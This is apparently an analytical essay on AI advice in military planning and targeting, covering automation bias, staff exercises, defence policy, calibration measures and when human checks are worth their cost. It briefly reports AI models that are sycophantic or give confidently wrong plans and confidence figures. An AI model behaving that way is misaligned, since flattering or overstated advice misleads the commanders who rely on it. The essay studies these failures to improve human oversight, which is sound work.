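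For comparison, a headquarters could run the original search on ten nearby houses that nobody suspects. If each of them also produces about 15,000 items, the analyst has learned nothing about the suspected house. Moore advises examining the chain of evidence and looking for independent sources before deciding. These checks would be quick, since the system that finds supporting items in seconds can look for contrary ones just as fast. At the congressional hearing on military AI in September 2026, Steven Feldstein also said that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, according to Military Times.

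### What speed is for

Commanders have good reasons to want fast advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war with Iran that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or even days, and that people still make the final decisions on what to shoot (Democracy Now!, *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*). A headquarters that makes the right decision too late can lose people. It may also face an enemy with fewer scruples. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that experts advise the US military to prepare for fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may lack the same oversight. NDU Press (2026) argues more broadly that superiority in analysing data has become critical to military superiority in general.

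AI can also make a headquarters harder for an enemy to find. If software does more of the routine work, a commander needs fewer staff and less equipment, so the command post emits fewer signals. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to cut the jobs that produce information while keeping most of the experienced officers who can challenge it. Cutting both groups equally would save more money but leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

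Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, quotes him as describing the systems as tools to assist human experts. On this view, AI gives analysts more time to be sceptical, and Moore argued in October 2026 that it should.

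Whether faster planning leads to more questioning of assumptions depends on how the commander uses the time saved. In the trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the software was about 18 minutes faster than the human planners. A commander could spend those minutes checking three assumptions for six minutes each, but asking for 18 more plans would use up all the time.

The same software can therefore be used with careful or careless approval. Anna Mysyshyn warned the September hearing not to mistake an approval button for control. She doubted that someone supervising several systems at once could recognise a bad recommendation in time to stop it, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. At the pace of the opening of the war with Iran, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, one person approving every strike without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty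 people working at all times would have had nearly half an hour for each. Staff had presumably reviewed many of the targets in advance, but a review done months earlier could not show what had changed since.

Mysyshyn proposed testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can interrupt them. Joseph Chapa, a former US officer and scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that small changes to a statistical AI system's inputs can produce very different results. A planner could check a recommendation by changing the harbour depth entered into the system by a few centimetres and seeing whether the recommended landing site moves. Both witnesses also wanted systems whose decisions investigators could trace afterwards.

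More time would help but would not solve the whole problem. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people followed wrong answers even without a deadline.

### When accepting is the easy choice

A procedure makes acceptance the default when a recommendation goes ahead unless someone objects, or when rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. Suppose accepting takes one click, while rejecting requires a written reason and a ten-minute phone call to a supervisor. An officer who rejects five recommendations in a shift spends 50 minutes on the phone. Accepting more of them would make the shift easier, even though nobody has ordered the officer to do so.

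*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an extreme case of machine advice in a fictional scene. A lieutenant colonel faces an alert about a drone swarm over the Baltic. Software has already drafted the strike orders and filled in a notice to NATO, both unasked. A countdown runs beside the authorisation button while a synthetic voice announces how fast the risk is growing. The scene is evidence of what two writers at the US Army War College fear, but it is not evidence about any existing system.

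There are signs of milder versions in practice. GZERO World, introducing an interview with Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, describes operators who increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine is bringing up or why. Manson says the US military knows that AI is prone to sycophancy and bias. War on the Rocks cites work by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita on how little protection a human approver offers when the screen's design encourages deference.

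Civilian research gives good reason to take defaults seriously. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies, on subjects from savings to organ donation, and found that people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default. The effect varied widely between studies, and few of the choices resembled military ones.

The usual remedy for over-reliance on a machine's advice is to make people think before they can accept it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients that would make a meal healthier, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation. However, the designs that reduced over-reliance most also received the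 worst ratings. A headquarters that chose its software by asking users which version they preferred might therefore pick the one with which they would follow wrong advice most often.

A simpler measure would be to require a sentence of justification for accepting the machine's advice as well as for rejecting it. Making rejection the default would be safer for a target that doesn't need to be attacked immediately, such as a building, but it could be disastrous for a ship with a missile approaching, as the crew of the Stark found when they held their fire in 1987.

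### What staff exercises found

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course at the US Army War College played a game set in the Pacific. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as the players had permission, they asked it for a solution. Its plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

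About 30 minutes into play, the team realised the plan could not work. One member still defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf describe the case as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. They report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to correct the plan.

A popular remedy, recommended by Wilcox and Metcalf, is for planners to think about a problem before consulting AI. In this case the team had already had to wait, but the players still anchored on the machine's plan. Waiting is probably not enough unless the team writes something down in that time. A list of available ships and fuel, made before anyone opened the program, would have exposed the fault in minutes.

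In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training used an AI model, Donovan, to help them propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They ended with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they did not simply copy it. But they and the model both made the mistake of overlooking Taiwan, which was absent from the scenario, the strategists' papers and proposals, and the model's answers.

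One exercise with a model released in 2024 cannot support Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations, and Taiwan was hardly an unprecedented case. The model may have relied only on the material it was given, as the students did. A narrower and more useful lesson is that a staff that gives a model only its own papers may get advice with the same blind spots. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they give no scores to compare with those of teams working without AI.

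In four of the five planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to a language model. The college tracked their use through surveys and the vendor's records. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that students used it most during mission analysis, when planners are still gathering ideas, and less in later steps. Those who kept using it later reported better answers, though they may have been the keenest or most skilled users.

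Students also used the model more when they worked outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and found its answers redundant. Asking for help with an unfamiliar subject is reasonable, but officers consulted the model most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. An artillery officer who would probably notice an impossible firing range may miss an impossible unloading rate.

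Many students were enthusiastic at first but became frustrated when they could not get useful products from the tool, and they often asked each other instead. That may have hurt the trial, but it is a healthy habit in a staff, because a colleague from another section may know something that is not written down. The college's trials describe how students used the tool, but they were not designed to measure whether it produced better plans.

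Only the Nellis trial, which lasted two weeks, compared the quality of machine and human plans. The software's plans scored far higher for viability, but it worked from carefully prepared data. War on the Rocks notes that experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. A viability score also doesn't show whether a plan was the best one or would survive an enemy who fed the system decoys and false signals.

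### Models that challenge the plan

A language model has no career at stake, so it seems well suited to challenging a staff's assumptions. A proposal in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for AI to be built as "an incorruptible partner for intellectual honesty" instead of a compliant assistant. Chapa and Cantu propose fixed checkpoints, such as mission analysis and risk assessment, at which planners must use AI to test their assumptions. Staff could easily treat a compulsory checkpoint as a formality and paste in a list of objections without considering them.

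The best account from a working headquarters is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026), in which a Marine planner at US Forces Japan describes using several language models to work out how the command should define its purpose. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, and it answers to different authorities for these jobs. Each definition the models produced was tidy and defensible, but worked only by playing down one of the command's roles.

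Because new versions took almost no effort to produce, the planners could generate many and look for where each one failed. They concluded that no single definition would work and recommended that the commander accept three distinct roles. The models produced the rival plans and the planners found the faults, which is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy. Denzel reports this as a success, but he was a participant, and nobody ran the same planning without AI to see whether the staff would have reached the same answer.

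He also saw the opposite effect. Some staffs treated a coherent AI recommendation as if it were a decision, even while repeating that judgement cannot be automated. His remedy is to brief every AI-generated version together with an analysis of where it fails, so that the commander sees what decision the staff need. A colonel can check the slides to see whether this has been done.

A controlled experiment outside the armed forces gives some support to using a machine as a critic. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation and added a language model as devil's advocate. When the language model argued against the recommendation, groups showed signs of relying on the recommendation more appropriately, and they did not find the work much harder. The experiment did not compare the language model with a sincere human dissenter, who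 did better than an assigned one in Nemeth's experiments. A machine cannot be sincere in the sense that seemed to matter in those experiments, because nobody thinks it risks its reputation by objecting.

An armed force could test a machine critic before relying on it by taking 40 old exercise plans and planting a serious fault, such as missing fuel, in half of them. If the model flags 18 of the 20 faulty plans but also 17 of the 20 sound ones, its warnings do little to help planners tell them apart. If it flags 18 faulty plans and only four sound ones, its warnings are worth a planner's time.

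### What current policy requires

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive generally doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts a plan or an intelligence report, because it applies to weapons. Yet such software can determine what a commander believes long before anyone uses a weapon, as the report on the Chinese ship nearly did.

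The department's January 2026 AI strategy pushes for wider and faster use of AI. It calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its working methods around the technology, and it aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at every classification level. Intelligence experts complain that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the results, according to a CNN report relayed by Hindustan Times.

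The office responsible for such standards has been short-staffed. According to Young Journalists Club, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February. The department's coordinating council on responsible AI also had no charter to define its members' responsibilities or how often it should meet. The vacancies leave few people to write guidance for three million users, though they do not prove that anyone used a particular system without supervision.

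Training is the other gap. Chapa asked Congress for more AI education across the forces and special courses for people working on targeting and intelligence. Wilcox and Metcalf would have planners make a model fail in training before they use one in operations, so that they see its limits for themselves. That seems more promising than a lecture on hallucination, since the Marine students already knew that models make things up. It would also let a logistics planner learn which errors to expect in logistics.

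British rules apply to more staff work because the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a November 2024 directive, covers AI across defence and not only in weapons. It implements five principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One is that humans must be clearly responsible for AI systems. Another requires that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and that designers build systems that make this possible. To meet that requirement, a colonel whose screen shows the port as "95% likely" to open by day three would have to know what the 95% refers to and how often the system has been right when it displayed that figure.

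## How much is a source's stated confidence worth?

Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and measuring it requires a record of the source's past confidence figures and the outcomes. If a program has made 200 recommendations at 90% confidence and 150 proved right, its accuracy at that level is 75%, which is 15 points below its stated confidence. Bad luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large over 200 cases, but it might over 20, since a program that really was right 90% of the time would still get 15 or fewer right in about 4% of runs of 20.

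### Measuring the gap

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort cases into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in band k and N is the total number of cases. Suppose the same program also made 300 recommendations at 60% confidence, and 195 (65%) of them were right. The error is then 9 points (200/500 × 15 + 300/500 × 5).

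The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so this program's overconfidence at 90% and slight underconfidence at 60% count the same way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus overall accuracy. For this program that is 72% minus 69%, or 3 points, a reassuringly small gap only because the two errors partly cancel. A commander who acts only on the 90% recommendations will still find them correct 15 points less often than stated.

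ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that the result also depends on where researchers draw the bands. Suppose 100 answers given at 82% confidence are right 92% of the time, and 100 given at 98% are right 88% of the time. In a single band from 80% to 100%, average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the measured error is zero. If the two groups were in separate bands, each would show a gap of 10 percentage points.

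A more serious weakness is that a source can have no calibration error and still be useless for choosing between cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer. If a program is right about 75% of targets and displays 75% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but an officer with time to check only five of 20 targets can't use that figure to decide which five.

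Researchers measure this ability separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds only 0.01, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. None of these measures accounts for how serious a mistake is, so a mistake about a school counts the same as one about an empty shed.

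### Rare targets and second reports

Accuracy figures can mislead when the target is rare. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and a classifier detects 90% of launchers but also flags 5% of other vehicles. Among 1,000 vehicles, it flags 45 of the 50 launchers and about 47 of the 950 other vehicles. A flagged vehicle is therefore a launcher only about 49% of the time.

An officer needs to know how often this classifier's flags are right, which depends on how common launchers are as well as on the software. A vendor could truthfully advertise the classifier as 95% accurate, because it labels about 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate, since 950 of the vehicles aren't launchers.

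A second report helps a great deal if it is independent. A flag is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (90% against 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 18. The first flag raises the probability from 5% to about 49%, and a second of the same quality raises it to about 94%. If the second report comes from the same image, the probability stays at 49%, however many analysts or programs repeat it.

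Many pairs of reports fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of the false alarms come from dummy launchers good enough to fool any sensor. A drone and a satellite will both flag such a dummy, even if they take separate pictures. Two flags then raise the probability to about 79% instead of 94%. To judge how much a second report adds, staff have to ask what could make both reports wrong at once.

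### How intelligence staffs express doubt

NATO's grading system rates the source and the information separately. Staff give the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They give the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth. A usually reliable agent may pass on an improbable rumour (B5), and an unreliable one may report something that others have confirmed (E1). This lets staff doubt a claim without insulting the person who brought it.

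In practice, the letter grade for a source's reliability and the number grade for a report's credibility tend to match. When J. D. Baker and colleagues (1968) examined reports from US Army exercises, most had matching grades such as B2, which suggests that raters let their opinion of the source decide both. Raters could do the same with software. The letter should reflect a program's record in trials, and the number should reflect the other evidence about a particular vehicle. A display of "90%" provides neither, because it is the program's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

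Britain separates likelihood from confidence. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts. It assigns words to seven ranges of probability:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
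| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts use words rather than numbers because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They also give a separate rating of high, moderate or low analytical confidence. The rating depends on the information behind the judgement, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. It also indicates how easily new information could change the judgement.

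For example, two ports might both be "likely" to open by day three. Engineers have inspected the first and found a crane that works about two times in three. Nobody has visited the second, and its estimate is based on one old photograph. Sending someone to the second port could change its estimate completely, while another look at the crane would change little. A single percentage for each port would not show this difference.

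Readers often misunderstand the words a source uses to say how likely something is. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the CIA analyst who oversaw it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

Later research found more agreement about most such words, but not about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises studies in which some people took it to mean almost no chance and others a nearly even chance. Negative words such as "unlikely" also produced less precise estimates than positive ones. The British scale uses "realistic possibility" for 40–50% rather than "possible" alone, but readers who haven't learned the scale may still take the phrase to mean a higher or lower chance.

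David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested probability phrases from climate reports in 24 countries and found that readers generally interpreted them as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range accompanied each phrase. A staff could likewise write "likely (55–75%)" in the sentence itself instead of relying on a key that a busy commander may not consult.

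### The Turing Institute exercise

Software adds another layer of uncertainty that analysts must explain to people who may know little about it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how they should do so. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, produced the study at the request of the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, then gave 16 senior officials an exercise about election security, with invented results from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

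The officials scrutinised these results much more closely than they normally scrutinise intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with output that nobody could explain, and they wanted other sources to corroborate it. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They would have used its results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

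We can't tell whether the officials were too sceptical, because the results were fictional and their reliability had not been tested. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study deliberately left out operational and tactical decisions, so an officer approving targets at speed might behave quite differently.

Technical knowledge also affected who spoke, with expert officials leading the discussion and others left out of parts of it. One explained, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." An authority gradient can therefore form around whoever understands the software, even among people of similar rank. This might help a junior analyst with technical training be heard more, but a senior official might stop asking sensible questions about the intelligence.

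Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts reduce a system's technical measures to two, its accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine these into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would inform the likelihood term and the analytical confidence rating that officials see. Combining the measures would make reports easier to read but would discard information. An erratic system with high average accuracy and a steady one with lower accuracy could receive the same rating, although the erratic one is more likely to surprise its users.

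They also proposed technical annexes for readers who want them, short expert briefings just before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They asked PHIA to set standard terms for AI's limitations and to decide when a report must disclose that analysts used AI. PHIA's public guidance of March 2025, published 11 months after the study, doesn't mention AI, though classified guidance may go further. The UK MoD's directive on dependable AI is a general policy and doesn't set standard terms for intelligence reports.

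The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has gone further on disclosure by labelling machine-generated products, according to Breaking Defense. The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. An officer can use it to work out which step to question, but it does not show how often the machine is right.

### Language models' confidence figures

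A language model will give a confidence figure if asked, but it generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. But in the experiments, some models' figures are quite informative, while others' are almost worthless.

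Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on some easy ones, as people tend to be.

One of the tests varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated the chance that the guess was close. The researchers calculated the true chances from US life tables. The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but not nearly enough. For a guess within 20 years, they averaged 81% confidence when the true chance was 92%. For a guess within one year, they averaged 34% when the true chance was about 10%.

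Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better. Their average calibration error on the lifespan questions was about 4 points, compared with 15 for the other models. The correlation between their confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. A military staff could have learned a good deal from a reasoning model's percentages but would have had good reason to ignore those from the weaker models.

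Newer models differ widely too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105).

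The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's most recent. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but their evidence for this is thin. The top two models' scores were identical to three decimal places, and a Brier score depends on whether a model knows the answer as well as on how well it judges its own certainty. The results do show that a recent model can still score badly. Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would have to be tested separately.

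The stated confidence of small models deserves particular suspicion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A headquarters that loses its network connection may have to run a model of this size on its own computers. The percentages that model gave would be nearly useless for deciding which of its answers to doubt.

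Models can be well calibrated when they have plenty of comparable cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested how well models could predict an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results on the same tasks. The calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Predicting when a damaged port will open is much harder, because planners rarely have records of 20 similar ports in similar wars.

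### How people read fluent and hedged answers

Most users never ask a model for a percentage and judge its certainty from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Unlike the participants, the researchers could also see the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer.

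Readers generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75–78% of the time, while readers did so only about 59–60% of the time, little better than guessing. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the text did not convey.

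Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. This is a particular risk in staff work, where a long annex looks like evidence of effort. Five pages about a port suggest that the captain who wrote them spent time on the work, but a model can produce five pages in seconds, so the length of its output is no evidence of care.

Readers had the least confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure", more in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began with "I am sure". When the researchers selected answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging reliability. But they did not choose more correct answers, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A planner who learns that a figure is doubtful likewise needs somewhere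 else to look it up. The experiment used older models, but readers' lack of knowledge does not depend on a model's age.

Hedges are useful only if the model uses them in the right places. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include expressions of certainty in their answers. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded most strongly, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was wrong in 49%. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. "The port opens on day three" may therefore be more persuasive than "I am certain the port opens on day three", perhaps because it reads as a fact.

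GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, but bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. In a multinational headquarters, an American and a Japanese officer could therefore read equivalent warnings in their own languages and take different levels of risk.

Models can also change the meaning of analysts' probability words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers. The models ranked them in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher values. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier research in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they already treated the statement it described as true. If a staff uses a model to summarise reports, the summary could make "unlikely" sound more or less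 alarming to the commander than the analyst intended, even if no one edits the original.

Showing a percentage beside each recommendation may not be enough either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews research in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. It also describes an experiment in which people's trust depended much more on a model's overall accuracy than on its confidence in each prediction. The West Point cadets likewise paid attention to whether a source had completed its testing, though they never saw its confidence in a particular answer.

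### Why good calibration can fail in war

If a program's claims made with 90% confidence have been right 75% of the time, a headquarters that knows this can read 90% as 75%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several statistical methods for making such corrections after training. These methods work as long as new cases resemble past ones, but in war the enemy has a strong incentive to make them different.

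Even a change of camera angle can make a program's stated confidence unreliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a US Air Force test of an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting view. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time while indicating 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data and called the program "confidently wrong". The unfamiliar view that caused the errors also made the confidence figure meaningless, so the figure could not warn users.

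Average accuracy can hide a similar drop. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved since, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. An officer who relied on the overall average during a sandstorm would have thought the system at least twice as accurate as it was.

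Calibration can also fail when the software works as before. Suppose engineers test the launcher classifier on a range where half the vehicles are launchers. A flag is then right about 95% of the time, so they set the display to show 95%. In an area where only 5% of vehicles are launchers, the same flag is right 49% of the time, even though the detection and false alarm rates haven't changed. Before using the figure, staff need to ask what mix of vehicles the testers used.

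Conditions keep changing after a system enters service. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate over time as new data diverged from their training data. They also describe a feedback loop. If a model predicts launchers in one valley, commanders may send more drones there, and the extra sightings become new data. The model's confidence in that valley rises even though nobody has searched the next one. Linking models together can add to the problem, since a second model may receive the first one's guess as fact.

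Deliberate deception is worse than random error because the enemy chooses which mistakes the system makes. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies. Dummy builders copy the features that are visible from above, while the crews of real launchers hide those features under nets and trees. A dummy may therefore receive a higher confidence score than a real launcher, and an officer who attacks the most certain targets first would then waste missiles on the dummy.

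These problems make a record from actual operations more valuable than one from a test range. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models, US Air Force officer Perry (2026) argues that trust in them should come from measured performance in the field. Such a record is difficult to keep because commanders often learn whether a recommendation was right only if they accept it. If they reject the ones that look doubtful, the record will contain mostly easy cases and the system will look better than it is. Even an accepted recommendation can be hard to score. From the air, a burnt-out dummy may look much like a burnt-out launcher, so staff may record a mistake as a success.

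## How should scepticism vary with the confidence of the source?

There are good arguments both for doubting a confident source less than a hesitant one and for checking it harder. A source whose confidence matches its accuracy is right more often when it is sure. But confident advice also discourages staff from checking it, so its mistakes get through.

One reason to doubt confident claims less is that fewer of them are wrong if the source is calibrated. An officer with time to examine 20 claims would expect to find one mistake if the source made them at 95% confidence, and eight if it made them at 60%. Treating both groups with equal suspicion would waste much of that time.

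The case for checking a claim harder depends on how much other people check it. Suppose two colleagues independently check a claim made at 95% confidence, and each catches 60% of mistakes. The chance that the claim is wrong and both miss the mistake is 0.8% (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4). If nobody checks a claim made at 99% confidence because it seems certain enough, it still has a 1% chance of being wrong when it reaches the commander. The next check should then go to the 99% claim.

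Wrong advice may also be harder to resist when it is given confidently. In the decision scenarios of *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, participants were right 45.1% of the time when wrong AI advice came with low confidence and 40.4% when it came with high confidence. They were also surer of their own answers in the high-confidence cases. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the scenarios differed in other ways and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

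The two rules don't conflict if we separate an officer's belief, meaning how likely they think a claim is to be true, from the effort they put into checking it before acting. An officer can check a claim they think is 99% likely to be true because a mistake would kill people, and leave one they think is 50% likely unchecked because no decision depends on it.

### What to believe

Belief should follow the source's tested reliability at the level of confidence it has stated, not the stated figure itself.

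*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of an AI that rates a piece of code as correct with 99% confidence. To find out how reliable such ratings are, someone usually has to compare them with human checks on a pilot sample.

A source's confidence is no reason to believe it more if the source has no track record. The officer has to rely instead on how accurate similar sources have been and on the evidence for the claim.

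### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when the harm it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check uses 2 units of resources and catches 60% of mistakes, and each mistake caught saves 100 units. If the source is right 90% of the time, the check saves 6 units on average (0.10 × 0.6 × 100), so it is worth doing. If the source is right 98% of the time, the check saves only 1.2 units on average, which is less than it uses. The check breaks even when the source is right about 96.7% of the time, or 1 − 2 / (0.6 × 100).

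| Harm avoided | Chance of catching a mistake | Cost, including delay | Check if reliability is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2 | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 2 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 2 | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 12 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 12 | 98% |

Few sources can show that they are reliable enough to go unchecked when the stakes are high. To be 95% confident that a source is right more than 99.7% of the time, staff would need a record of about 900 comparable cases without a mistake. Even the 96.7% threshold would require about 90 cases. Hardly anyone who gives advice in war has such a record, so a check that takes little effort is nearly always worth making on a serious decision.

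Overstated confidence leads staff to skip checks they need. If a program displays 98% confidence but has been right 85% of the time at that level, an officer who relies on the display would expect a check to save 1.2 units and would skip it. Based on the program's record, the check would save 9 units, more than four times what it uses.

Catching a mistake also helps only if somebody can then do better. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In this model, a check is worth more when the worker is more likely to get the task right after rejecting the AI's answer, and less when redoing the task takes more effort.

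One clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases illustrate the model. The clinician apparently spent about 107 seconds per case checking the AI but caught only 9% of its mistakes. The 9% figure is fragile, because the clinician with AI help was right in just one more case than the AI alone (15 against 14). The clinician was right in 17 cases without the AI. Still, staff should measure how many mistakes a check catches before relying on it, since a person can spend a long time checking and find very few.

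### When checking does harm

Checks can reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose a check catches 60% of bad recommendations but also rejects 10% of sound ones, and losing a sound recommendation does as much harm as accepting a bad one. The check is then worthwhile only if the source is right less than about 86% of the time.

A source that is right 95% of the time makes 50 bad recommendations in every 1,000. If a check stops 30 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 good ones, a recommendation that fails the check is still 76% likely to be sound. Staff should then run a second, different check if there is time, and should not automatically discard the advice.

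Delay adds to the harm. If waiting for the answer does 10 units of harm on average, the total rises from 2 to 12 and the threshold drops from 96.7% to 80%. The losses aboard the frigate Stark show that delaying out of caution can be as deadly as firing too soon.

If checking advice is too burdensome, it is never the best choice, and people can only trust the advice or ignore it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives the condition for this in a model of readers who use AI answers. Suppose acting on sound advice gains 50 units, acting on bad advice loses 100, and checking catches every mistake. If checking reduces the payoff by 2 units, it is the best choice when the advice is between 4% and 98% likely to be right. If it reduces the payoff by 35 units, it is never the best choice, and the reader should trust the advice when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right and ignore it otherwise.

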